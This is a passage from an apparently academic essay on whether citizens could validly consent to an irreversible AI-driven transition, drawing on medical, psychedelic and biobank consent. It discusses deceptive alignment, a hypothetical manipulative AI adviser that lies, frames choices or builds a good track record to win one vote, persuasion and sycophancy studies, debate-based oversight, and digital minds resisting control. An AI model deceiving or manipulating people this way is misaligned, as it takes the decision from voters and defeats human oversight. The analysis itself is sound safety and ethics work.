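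However, Villiger notes that psychedelics may leave people more suggestible for some time after a session, so the patient may not fully control her later choices. The epiphany may also change what she wants to do with it. Jacobs quotes Saks and Golshan, who compare psychoanalysis to religious conversion. Someone may expect to return to her old life if she dislikes the new one, but once converted, she no longer wants to.

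The transition would leave people less room for Caporuscio's second step. A woman could decide how many digital minds to befriend and how much of their art to look at, but she could not choose, on reflection, to live in a world they didn't dominate.

### Testing the transition against Villiger's conditions

Villiger thinks his argument extends to other transformative treatments if the patient is suffering deeply, needs a transformation to escape that suffering, and has good evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. His evidence depends on earlier patients and on the supportive setting of a clinical trial. He does not discuss AI, so applying these conditions to the transition proposal is an inference.

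**A bad present state.** Many voters would not meet this condition because, like the saxophonist, they have lives they value. The destitute and the dying might meet it. Suppose a comfortable teacher scores her present life at 80 and a destitute man scores his at 10. Both would give 90 to a transition that went well and 0 to one that went badly. If they maximize expected utility, the teacher should vote for the transition only if its chance of going well is above about 89%, while the destitute man should vote for it if that chance is above about 11%.

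His lower threshold depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If a transition that went badly would score −200, he would need a 72% chance of success. Having little to lose is a good reason to gamble only if things can't become much worse, and an irreversible transition might make them worse than destitution.

Neither he nor a dying woman needs the transition itself the way a depressed patient may need a new outlook. He needs food and a home, and she needs a cure. If AI has made vast new resources available, a tiny fraction of them could pay for both, whoever received the rest. Their suffering is therefore a reason to vote "yes" only if nobody will help them otherwise, and a government that would help them only if the plan went ahead would be exploiting their need.

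Suffering can also affect how people judge a risk. *Psychedelics in Mental Health* describes interviews by Poppe and colleagues with people who had treatment-resistant depression and were considering psychedelic trials. Hope and demoralisation both influenced their motives. The dying woman has a strong reason to accept a risky plan, but hope might also lead her to underestimate the risk.

Voters who are content today might still meet the condition if rejecting the plan would lead to a terrible future. Jacobs observes that in some medical decisions every option is transformative, as when parents must choose between a child's death and the child's survival with a permanent disability. Advanced AI might change human life beyond recognition however people voted. Voters would then have to compare the plan with the future that followed a "no" vote, which they can't know from experience the way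 a depressed patient knows her depression.

**Earlier patients.** No voter meets this condition, not even one who is destitute or dying. Villiger's patients can read the accounts of people who had the same illness and the same treatment. He admits in a note that many participants in the studies behind today's evidence probably could not have relied on reflective replacement, because the evidence did not exist yet. Voters deciding on an AI-driven transition would be in the same position as those participants.

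Villiger applies his favourable risk figures only to the kinds of patients who took part in the psychedelic trials. Those trials excluded people with psychotic or bipolar disorders, so the good results do not show that psychedelics are safe for them. Without a trial of the AI-driven transition, there would be no measured results that applied to any group of humans.

A small risk is also more serious when everyone shares it. If 360 people took a drug and none suffered serious harm, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as 0.8%. In medicine, that would mean harm to about eight patients in a thousand, and doctors could learn from the first cases and warn the rest. In the AI transition, a 0.8% risk of disaster would probably mean a 0.8% chance of harming everyone at once, so there would be no early cases to learn from.

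**A supportive setting.** Participants in psychedelic trials get screening, preparation and hours of support. Smith and Sisti note that current protocols have therapists work in pairs so that they can consult and watch each other. A government could provide some support during a transition, such as counselling and towns where humans still ran the schools and clinics. People with close families and human neighbours would probably cope best. A lonely man who already depended on an AI companion might have nobody to turn to except AIs, which had benefited from the plan.

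Support would also have to work in conditions where no one had tested it. Villiger expects that ordinary clinics will offer less support than trials do, and that this could worsen the balance of benefits and risks. He recommends relaxing the controls gradually, studying the effects, and stopping once the balance is no longer favourable. A plan that covers the whole population and cannot be undone could not be stopped in this way.

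## Depending on an adviser one cannot check

A voter would learn about the transition mostly from the adviser, so whether her consent was valid would depend on whether she had good reason to trust the adviser. People can give valid consent while relying on an expert. Few patients understand why their surgeon prefers one artificial heart valve to another, but they can still give informed consent to the operation. However, patients have ways of telling whether a surgeon deserves their trust, and most of these depend on other people who know as much as the surgeon.

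### Why patients can trust doctors they do not understand

In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman describes five kinds of evidence someone can use to choose between experts when she can't follow their reasoning: how well the experts answer each other's arguments, how many other experts agree with them, what qualifications they hold, whether they have interests or biases, and how often they have been right before.

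A man who needs a new heart valve can ask another cardiologist, check that his surgeon has a licence, find out how many of her patients survived, and ask whether the valve's manufacturer pays her. She also has a reason to be careful, because he or his family can sue if she is negligent. He probably won't bother with most of these checks, but his trust can still be reasonable because other people have already checked her. Examiners marked her papers, and the anaesthetists who work beside her would notice if too many of her patients died.

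These checks sometimes fail. Dr Spence and Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician were both qualified, but it took lawsuits to reveal what they had not told their patients. Still, judges with no medical training could follow the evidence once other doctors had explained it.

### Which checks would survive

Voters could easily get a second opinion from another AI system, but they would struggle to tell how much weight to give it. Goldman points out that agreement among experts is evidence only if they reached their views at least partly independently. If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, their agreement is no further evidence that he is right. Two AI systems that the same company trained on much the same data might also lack that independence. If both were digital minds, they would also share an interest in the 99.99%.

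Licensing boards test doctors on questions whose answers the examiners know. Examiners could confirm in the same way that a superintelligent adviser knew medicine, law and engineering, but they could not mark its answers to questions that no human can answer. Voters would need its help most with those questions. AI researchers also worry about "deceptive alignment", in which a system behaves as its developers want during testing and pursues other goals once it is in use.

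A surgeon who lies to her patients can lose her licence, her income and her reputation. If an AI adviser lied, a court could fine the company that built it, but money would be little help to people who had lost their share of the future, and digital minds might be running the courts by then.

People could still rely in part on track records and human experts. Anyone could check whether the adviser had correctly predicted last year's harvests, and engineers could check the parts of the plan they understood, such as whether the promised energy supply was physically possible.

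Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that when one party is far more capable than the others, the checks on it tend to fail together. If a central bank reveals little about its reasoning, other checks can still hold, because legislators can question its governors, see whether inflation is on target and replace the people in charge. According to Rost, this works only because the legislators and their staff can judge the bank's performance for themselves. Transparency, questioning and sanctions all depend on that ability, so they would all weaken if the overseers lost it.

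Rost writes about AI systems that hold public authority, whereas the adviser only recommends and the voters decide. But people may stop using their power to disagree. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, asks whether a judge deciding on bail will ever go against an opaque AI system that labels someone "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to simple systems on familiar questions, he thinks it would be hard for people to disagree with a superhuman one. Some of those simple systems do not warrant deference. Rost cites research in which a risk-assessment tool used in American courts performed no better than untrained volunteers with very little information.

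### Three ways advice can fail

The adviser might be dishonest. Suppose it expects digital minds to take over the human share within a century but tells voters that the share is safe. This lie damages disclosure, because it hides a material fact, and voluntariness, because it deceives the voters, even if they understood everything they were told.

An honest adviser could also decide the vote through its choice of words. In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker and colleagues asked patients, students and doctors to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. Some read how many patients would survive each treatment, and others read how many would die. The figures were equivalent, but 18% of the first group chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% of the second.

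Similarly, if the new resources were a million times what humanity has now, the adviser could truthfully tell voters either that humans would gain a hundred times their present wealth or that they would get a ten-thousandth of everything new. An adviser that picked the first description because it would produce a "yes" would be controlling the voters' choice, which damages voluntariness. If it had no such aim, it would instead damage understanding, because many voters would not notice that the other description was equally true. Every explanation has to be worded somehow, so this problem never disappears completely. But a patient usually hears about her illness from relatives, nurses and other patients as well as her doctor, while a single adviser might describe the transition to everyone.

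Finally, the adviser might be honest, balanced and right, but for reasons no human can follow. This damages understanding but leaves the other elements mostly intact, and the damage is greatest if voters can't grasp the outcome either. Conitzer compares that situation to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk first, but it can't understand the question about moving. Its owner might correctly judge that it would be happier in Turkey, but the dog would not have consented to the move.

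In all three cases, the voter would hear a fluent and confident recommendation, and she could not tell from it alone which kind of adviser she had.

### What an endorsement is worth

Bayes' theorem, which gives the probability that a claim is true after new evidence, can show how much an endorsement should count when a voter is unsure whether the adviser is honest. In this invented example, the voter starts with a probability of 0.5 that the proposal is good. Both kinds of adviser endorse 95% of good proposals. An honest adviser also endorses 5% of bad proposals by mistake, while a manipulative adviser endorses 95% of them.

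Let t be the voter's trust, meaning the probability she gives to the adviser being honest. The chance that the adviser would endorse a bad proposal is then

b = 0.05t + 0.95(1 − t),

and after an endorsement, the probability that the proposal is good is

P(good given endorsement) = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + b).

| Trust in the adviser's honesty | Chance it would endorse a bad proposal | Probability the proposal is good after one endorsement |
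|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

A voter who is certain that the adviser is manipulative learns nothing about a proposal's quality from the adviser's endorsement, because such an adviser endorses good and bad proposals equally often. If a voter instead starts with a 0.9 probability that the adviser is honest, an endorsement should lower that to about 0.83, because manipulative advisers endorse proposals more often than honest ones do.

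She might then ask a second adviser that she also trusts at 0.9. How much she learns depends on how the two are related.

| Second adviser's answer | Probability the proposal is good |
|---|---|
| A copy of the first adviser endorses it | 0.87 |
| A related system endorses it, which makes its own mistakes but is honest only if the first adviser is | 0.91 |
| An independent adviser endorses it | 0.98 |
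| An independent adviser rejects it | 0.28 |

The copy adds nothing because it would have given the same answer whatever the truth was. Related systems help a little, but a hundred more of them would still leave the probability at about 0.91. Their agreement makes an honest mistake very unlikely, but it cannot rule out that all of them are manipulative. The comfortable teacher who needed an 89% chance of success to vote for the transition should not vote for it on one endorsement from an adviser she trusts at 0.9, but two independent endorsements would be enough.

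In practice, she would have to estimate how independent the advisers are, as well as how honest. Rival companies may train their systems on much of the same text, and one adviser might manipulate the other.

The figure of 0.87 could also mislead her because it looks like a weather forecast. Ji argues that AI systems can make radical uncertainty look like ordinary uncertainty. Ordinary uncertainty concerns facts that better predictions could settle, such as whether a university will admit a particular student. Radical uncertainty arises in choices like those Paul describes, where people learn what an outcome is worth to them only by living through it. When an AI system scores a path or calls it the best one, the future can look more settled than it is.

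Ji describes a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, while AI is also reorganising the entry-level jobs that the degree leads to. The adviser's forecasts would have the same weakness on a larger scale, because AI systems would help run the world the adviser was describing.

The worked example is open to Ji's criticism, since it assumes that the proposal is simply good or bad by a standard the voter already has. Ji recommends "existential honesty", meaning that AI systems should make clear what they can't know and which values their recommendations presuppose. This would improve disclosure, but it would not settle how anyone should vote. Ji argues philosophically and does not measure how often people make the mistake. Rough probabilities can still be useful for comparison. Even if 0.87 means little on its own, the example shows that voters have much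 more to gain from one independent adviser than from a hundred related ones.

### How well AI systems persuade

A voter may trust the adviser more than it deserves. If the evidence supports a trust of only 0.5 but she puts it at 0.9, she will be 87% sure of a proposal when she should be 66% sure. The adviser could also change her view of the proposal directly, and recent experiments show that AI systems are already good at changing people's political opinions.

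In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring its arguments to the individual added less than half a percentage point to its persuasive effect on average. That small effect is mildly reassuring about an adviser that knows each voter's concerns, although a superintelligent one might make much better use of them. Less reassuringly, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

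*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) then compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system that tried to change their mind, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political subject did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% after talking to the different groups of humans.

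The AI systems seem to have won by supplying more information. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but when the researchers limited them to human speeds and message lengths, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no correlation with the share of the partner's claims that were false. Voters would have little chance of detecting a dishonest adviser by talking to it.

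The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21p and the fundraisers raised it by about 7p.

When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. A government could therefore make a vote on the transition somewhat safer by requiring the adviser to write short, slow messages and by leaving several months between the adviser's campaign and the vote. The delay might not help if people kept consulting the adviser every day, and nobody has tested whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

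The participants were online volunteers discussing ordinary policies with a partner who might have been human or AI, and they might be more careful about a permanent change to their grandchildren's lives. But the AI systems had a larger advantage with people who knew less about an issue, and nobody knows much about living among digital minds. Persuasion doesn't always make consent defective. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI persuasion could leave people better informed if the claims are accurate. A voter who changed her mind because she learned something true and important would have made a better choice that was no less voluntary.

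### Advisers that agree too much

The AI systems in those experiments had instructions to change people's minds. Ordinary chatbots tend to agree with users instead, because developers train them partly on human ratings. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

Sycophancy can mislead people without any false statements. Suppose a voter tells the adviser that she thinks the transition would be good for the arts, and it responds with true examples that fit her idea. Each example looks like fresh evidence, but the adviser picked it because of what she had said. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) models this mathematically. Someone with initial evidence d₀ picks a hypothesis h* with probability p(h*|d₀). The AI generates an example d₁ that fits h*, and she updates her beliefs as if it had come from the world at random. Averaged over the hypotheses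 she might have picked and the examples she might have seen, her updated belief in any hypothesis h is still p(h|d₀), so the conversation has brought her no closer to the truth. But as she sees more examples, she becomes increasingly confident in the hypothesis she happened to pick. She can make this mistake even if she reasons perfectly, as long as she does not know how the AI chooses its examples.

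One study asked 557 people to guess a rule that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 satisfied. The rule was that all three numbers must be even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". A chatbot then showed them more sets of numbers. When the sets were random examples of the rule, 29.5% of participants found it. When the chatbot was told to choose examples that also fitted the participant's guess, 8.4% did. With no instructions on choosing examples, only 5.9% did, and the chatbot inflated people's confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. The task took about five minutes, and more people dropped out of the random group, so the exact gap is uncertain. But the study shows how an adviser could mislead voters using only true examples.

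People may also trust an AI system more when it flatters them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered studies with 1,604 participants in total. Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot, and others read a chatbot's response to an invented conflict. As Batista and Griffiths summarise the findings, sycophantic responses made people more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the conflict. Participants also trusted the sycophantic systems more and rated them as less biased. A voter might feel that her adviser is impartial because it keeps agreeing with her.

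People may come to avoid friends and relatives, who could offer the disagreement that the adviser did not. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) followed people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI over several weeks. The conversations made participants feel good at the time but did not make them more intellectually humble or more connected to the people around them.

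The best evidence on how often real conversations go wrong comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. They used AI to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 by "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to believe something false, adopt a value judgement that was not their own, or act against their values. About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) carried a severe risk of false beliefs. This risk usually came from Claude agreeing with what a user already believed, and less often from invented facts.

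These rates are low, but they include many conversations about computer code. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those about society and culture, which are closer to what a voter would discuss. Some users asked Claude to write their personal messages and later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues mostly measured risk, because a single conversation rarely shows what happened afterwards. They found signs that users had acted on false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations, which is probably an underestimate.

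In a separate set of rated conversations, users gave more approval than average to those with moderate or severe risks. A government that asked voters whether they were happy with the adviser's help would therefore learn little about how well the adviser had served them.

### Letting AI systems check each other

Voters might do better if they heard two AI systems argue. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei propose training AI systems to argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They hope that telling a convincing lie is harder than exposing one, so a judge could reach the right answer to a question she could not have worked out alone.

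Early experiments with AI debate were encouraging. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gave AI debaters a story that the judges could not read. The debaters argued for different answers to a question about the story and could quote from it as evidence. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. Weaker AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, which suggests that persuasive AI is less dangerous when it faces an equally persuasive opponent.

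*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with hearing from a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing one expert. The results also suggest that as experts become more skilled, debates become more useful but a lone expert becomes more misleading, because they are better at keeping important evidence from the judge. A voter with only one superintelligent adviser would be in the same position as the judges who heard one expert.

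However, these judges could understand a quoted passage as soon as they saw it, so they lacked information rather than ability. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also tested AI judges on subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the debaters had no hidden text to quote. Judges still did better with debate than when they heard from a single AI system, but not reliably better than when they answered alone. This is closer to the voter's position when she cannot understand her adviser's reasons. The experimenters also had an answer key, and nobody has one for whether humans should become a tiny minority. If both debaters were digital minds, perhaps neither would want to raise the strongest objection to the plan.

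Software could also check the adviser's reasoning. In *Automation Without Understanding*, Park (2026) proposes requiring AI systems that do consequential reasoning to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that software can verify. This works well in mathematics, where checking a proof can be much easier than finding one. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, and nine mathematicians published their verification the same day.

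Software alone would not have been enough to check the disproof. When one team had an automated system translate it into a language a proof checker could read, the system filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the check but proved nothing. Park also points out that a valid proof can have false premises or address the wrong objective. A computer could verify for voters that humans will keep their share if digital minds keep their promises, but it could not verify that digital minds will keep those promises.

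### Authority without understanding

Perhaps voters do not need to check the adviser's reasons. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz defends the service conception of authority. It holds that an authority is normally legitimate if following its directives helps people act on the reasons they already have better than following their own judgement would. A skier who wants to get home alive has good reason to obey an avalanche warning, even if she knows nothing about snow. On this view, voters should defer to the adviser if deferring would serve their own goals better than deciding for themselves.

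Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI authority, but argues that people must still be able to assess the authority's track record. The skier can find out how often avalanches followed past warnings. With a superintelligent system, people might not be able to work out what would have happened without its advice, and the system could influence the measures they used to judge it.

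Raz adds a further condition in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), that acting on the right reasons must be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for oneself. This is true of avalanches and of most technical questions about the transition, such as how to build power stations. It is much less clear for who should own the future. People often think they should make important decisions for themselves, even if someone else would choose better. A woman may want to choose her own husband, for example, even if her mother is a better judge of men.

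Even if the adviser met both conditions, that would not mean voters had consented. Raz explains when people ought to follow an authority, but someone who ought to accept a plan may not have accepted it. Rost makes a related point using the political philosopher David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing best gives someone the right to be in charge.

Rost concludes that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and the people they rule have roughly similar minds. This similarity lets citizens follow the reasons for a decision and contest it. Better tools might let people inspect an AI system that is merely opaque, but they would not help if its reasoning were too complex for any human to follow. Rost thinks philosophers need new theories for that case.

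One could object that an AI system nobody can understand was bound to fail a test built on democratic theory. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same test. Central banks, for example, largely meet its standard for accountability, while algorithms used in criminal sentencing partly fail its standard for legitimacy. So not every institution run by experts fails the test, but this does not fully answer the objection, because all of those institutions have overseers who can understand them. Someone who thinks good results are enough to justify authority could still reject the test.

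### Judging the adviser by its results

People often judge an adviser by its results when they can't check its reasoning. Goldman's example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. Someone who knows no astronomy can't assess the calculation, but she can see whether the sky goes dark on the predicted day. After enough correct predictions, she has good reason to believe the next one. If the adviser had spent ten years recommending medicines that worked and predicting recessions that happened, it would seem foolish to ignore it just because nobody could follow its reasoning. Patients took aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

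This is a good reply to anyone who thinks trust always requires understanding, but it only partly justifies trusting an adviser about the transition. A track record is evidence of honesty only if a dishonest adviser would have done worse. A manipulative adviser could give excellent advice whenever people could check it and save its one lie for the vote. Its record would then match an honest adviser's, so a voter who initially gave a 0.9 probability that the adviser was honest should still give 0.9 ten years later. The record would show that the adviser was competent, but she was worried about its motives.

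The adviser's track record would also cover the wrong questions. An adviser that can predict recessions in a human economy may be much less reliable about a society of digital minds, which nobody has observed. And some of what voters want to know, such as whether the digital minds would feel anything, has no visible result to check the adviser's answer against.

When people face a choice repeatedly, they can benefit from finding out that an adviser was wrong. A hospital that loses confidence in a diagnostic system can stop using it for the next patient. But voters could learn whether the adviser was right about the transition only by going through with it, and they could not go back if the adviser was wrong.

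## Staged, revocable and broad consent

People could agree to a process that starts small and continues only if they renew their consent, instead of approving the whole transition in one irreversible vote. Medical researchers ask for similar permission when they run biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for studies that nobody has planned yet.

### Broad consent

Researchers traditionally ask for consent to one study at a time. This is hard for biobanks, because a single sample may be used in dozens of projects a year and stored for decades. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual solution, broad consent. When donors join, staff tell them what the biobank is for, how it shares data and who supervises it. Researchers can then use their samples, without asking again, in any study that stays within those limits and has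 an ethics committee's approval.

*Understanding Broad Consent* explains that US rules require researchers to describe future research fully enough for a reasonable person to agree to it. Researchers can't list every future study, but the paper advises them to mention any that might raise moral or religious objections, such as work with embryonic stem cells.

Critics object that people cannot give informed consent to studies nobody has thought of. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that the main danger to participants is a leak of private information, which depends much more on how the biobank handles data than on any particular study. Staff can explain that risk when participants enrol.

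The reply works for leaks, but a study can also offend a participant's values without leaking anything. In one of their examples, a woman agrees to cancer research because she assumes it will never involve cloning human tissue. Cloning later becomes important to that research, and the biobank uses her sample for it because nobody recorded why she had agreed. She had chosen cancer research from a list of categories, so offering people more choices at the start does not solve the problem.

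Mikkelsen and colleagues want broad consent to be "deep". Reviewers would check every new study against the limits participants had agreed to, separately from the usual ethics review. Participants would also get regular reports, perhaps once a year, and their consent would remain valid only while the reports continued. Mikkelsen and colleagues accept that reviewers would sometimes misjudge what a participant would mind, and that firm limits would block some good research.

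### Dynamic consent

Dynamic consent uses a website or app to keep participants involved after they join. In its strictest form, they accept or refuse each new study. In *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments*, Wiertz and Boldt (2022) discuss the danger of "consent fatigue", in which people who get too many requests click "agree" without reading, as they do with privacy terms on websites. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that a relative may pressure someone answering at home, whereas clinic staff can talk to participants in private.

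Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent*, question whether study-by-study consent respects autonomy better than broad consent does. They imagine Melvin, who lets researchers use his genetic data for one study but not for another. He might have refused on a whim, pressed the wrong button, or had an unconscious bias against the woman leading the second study. In their view, respecting his autonomy does not require researchers to act on choices like these. This seems too strong, since a surgeon must not operate on a patient who refuses, even if she refuses on a whim. They are more persuasive when they separate information from control. A biobank could tell participants about every study and let them leave if they disliked one, without asking their permission each time.

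The CHRIS study of health in northern Italy takes a middle course, which Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*. Its 13,393 participants joined between 2011 and 2018 and agreed to research in broad areas such as heart disease. They can go online at any time to change some choices, such as whether outside researchers may use their data and what happens to their samples when they die. Other conditions are fixed, and people who reject them cannot join.

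Only 22 participants had changed a choice by 2018. Half the changes came within about 18 days of signing, but one came more than five years later. In a survey, participants said they valued being able to change their minds, even though hardly any did. Most may have been content with their choices, or they may have stopped thinking about them. The second explanation is hard to dismiss because *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* cites evidence that people's preferences when they first consent do not reliably predict their long-term opinions.

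### Open consent

The Personal Genome Project, which began at Harvard in 2005, publishes its participants' genomes and health data for anyone to use. A genome can identify the person it came from, so the project does not promise privacy, an approach it calls "open consent". People must read a study guide and answer every exam question correctly before they can sign, though they may retake each part until they pass (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, *Harvard Personal Genome Project*, 2014). Between June 2012 and December 2013, people opened 2,294 accounts on the project's website. About half of these accounts led to enrollment, and 674 stopped at the exam.

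The project's British counterpart, PGP-UK (2018), tells participants in its consent form that it is "impossible to accurately predict all of the possible risks". The form describes some of them, such as participants discovering that their father is not their biological father, or a stranger making synthetic copies of their DNA and planting them at a crime scene. Every six months, PGP-UK asks participants what has happened to them and their relatives because of the project. It may also ask them every five years whether the form described the risks adequately.

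Researchers who use open consent admit what nobody knows, but this does not help people judge whether taking part would suit them. The Harvard participants do seem to have understood what they agreed to. Fewer than 1% withdrew, and none left because of research showing that outsiders could identify some of them. But they were enthusiasts who had passed an exam, and a government could not take the vote away from citizens who failed one. It could instead test a random sample of voters before a referendum on the transition, and postpone the referendum if too few understood that the plan was permanent.

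A genome contains information about its owner's family, so participants also take risks on behalf of other people, as yes voters would. PGP-UK requires an identical twin's consent but only encourages participants to discuss the project with other relatives.

### When people cannot fully withdraw

PGP-UK participants can leave at any time, and the project will delete their data from its public website within six months, but it cannot recall copies that strangers have already downloaded. Participants have a month after getting their results to leave before the project publishes those results. *Genomic and environmental risk factors for cardiometabolic diseases in Africa* describes a similar limit in the AWI-Gen study, which destroys the stored samples of people who leave but cannot remove their data from an international database.

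Withdrawal is limited in these projects because data is easy to copy. In xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, it is limited because withdrawal could endanger others. A pig's organ could carry a virus that infects the patient and then spreads. In 2022, surgeons in Maryland gave David Bennett a genetically modified pig heart, and doctors later found signs of a pig virus that screening had missed. The US Public Health Service's 2001 guideline recommends monitoring recipients for life. It also advises them never to donate blood and to tell their close contacts about the risk of infection.

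A patient can refuse a pig heart transplant, but once she has the heart, she cannot leave the research as freely as other participants can. If she stopped giving blood samples, doctors might miss an infection that could kill her family or start an epidemic. One objection is that this restriction conflicts with the usual right to leave research at any time. Another is that a dying patient might promise anything to get a heart, and it is unclear whether doctors could hold her to that promise thirty years later.

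The best defence of the restriction is that she knows about it before she agrees, and that it covers only what is necessary to protect other people. She could still refuse further experiments. This defence would not work for a citizen who had voted against the transition, because she would have lost the ability to withdraw without agreeing to give it up.

### What makes consent to the unknown defensible

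People can reasonably consent to an unknown use if it has clear limits, independent reviewers enforce those limits, and participants are kept informed and can leave. These safeguards depend on each other. The right to leave depends on regular updates, because participants cannot use it if they have forgotten they joined. The limits depend on independent review, because they protect participants little if the people who want to exceed them also interpret them.

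None of these researchers discusses digital minds, so applying their work to the transition proposal is an inference. Broad consent depends on stable institutions. According to *Legal & ethical compliance when sharing biospecimen*, it requires that the biobank's administration remain in place and that new research not change the biobank's overall aims or governance. The transition might change who governs, so broad consent could cover early stages, while human courts still enforced the limits, but not a later stage that put digital minds in charge of the courts.

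A citizen also cannot withdraw from a society the way a donor withdraws from a biobank. Bruns and Winkler argue that consent gives people authority only over their own affairs. A donor can keep her blood out of a study, but her right to consent does not let her decide the direction of medical research as a whole. Voters could end the transition together by refusing to renew it. A government could offer those who lost the vote towns where humans still ran everything, but those towns would not be safe if the digital minds turned hostile.

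### A staged version of the transition

Percentages are a poor guide to how small the first stage should be. If the new resources are a million times what humanity has now, giving digital minds 0.1% of them would make digital minds a thousand times richer than humanity is today. A cautious first stage might give them resources worth 1% of humanity's present wealth, which is 0.000001% of the new resources. If each later stage made their total about ten times larger, they would reach 99.99% at the ninth stage. With ten years between stages, this would take eighty years. Resources not yet allocated would stay in reserve.

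In the first stage, humans and digital minds could share a few towns. The government would choose the human residents by lottery from volunteers, and follow the volunteers who weren't chosen as a comparison group. After eight years, independent reviewers would publish their findings, and the whole country would have two years to discuss them before voting on the next stage. The reviewers would have to track down residents who had left, since they might know the most about what went wrong. Only nine of the 26 people who withdrew from the Harvard project gave a reason.

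Each allocation should be a loan that ends unless voters renew it. By contrast, when participants refuse to sign a revised consent form, PGP-UK closes their accounts but keeps their data unless they ask for its removal. The CHRIS figures suggest that few people would bother to ask. If the transition continued until people objected, it might get through all nine stages without much support.

| Stage | Total resources of digital minds | What people would need to learn before the next vote |
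|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of humanity's present wealth | How residents' lives and values changed, and whether the government can take resources back |
| 2–3 | 10% of present wealth, then 100% | Whether human courts can still understand and settle disputes with digital minds |
| 4–5 | 10 times present wealth, then 100 times | Whether digital minds accept limits on their numbers, and whether people can still reject the adviser's recommendations |
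| 6–8 | 1,000 to 100,000 times present wealth | Whether humans keep their share when they may be unable to defend it |
| 9 | About a million times present wealth | There is no later vote |

The government could test whether it can take resources back by reclaiming some spare computing power at the end of the first stage, without depriving any digital mind of what it needs to live. If the digital minds resisted, voters would learn, with fairly little harm done, that resources may be hard to take back.

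### Whether early stages predict the last

Digital minds with little power have good reason to behave well, regardless of how they would behave with more power. Life in the first towns would also differ from life after the transition, because human courts would still be in charge and unhappy residents could move away.

The government could make some of the towns more realistic by having digital minds own 99.99% of the property, make up a large majority of the population and control the council. Human residents would then learn what it is like to be a tiny minority, but they would know that the rest of the country could rescue them. No small trial could show how digital minds would behave once no human could stop them.

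Voters could therefore stop the sequence while humans could probably still reverse it. If humans received their full share at the start, they would have 101 times their present wealth. Digital minds would have slightly less than humans at the fifth stage and about ten times as much as humans at the sixth, so the plan should not go beyond the fifth stage without very strong evidence. Wealth is only a rough guide to power, however, and humans might lose control much sooner.

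At that point, digital minds would have 0.01% of the new resources, the same share the original plan gives to humans. A total utilitarian would think it a terrible waste to stop there for good. But the rest would still be in reserve and later voters could decide to continue, so most of the loss would come from delay.

### Reviewers whom the stage has changed

Residents might approve of the first stage only because it had changed their values, so their approval, like other approval after the fact, would be weak evidence. As volunteers, they might also have been unusually keen on digital minds to begin with.

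Requiring separate majorities among the residents and among the volunteers who lost the lottery would help. Those volunteers would not know what life in the towns was like, but living there would not have changed their values. If both groups approved, neither ignorance nor changed values could explain the whole result. If they disagreed, the government could extend the stage and find out why. The pauses between stages would also give residents time to reflect on how they had changed, as patients can between therapy sessions.

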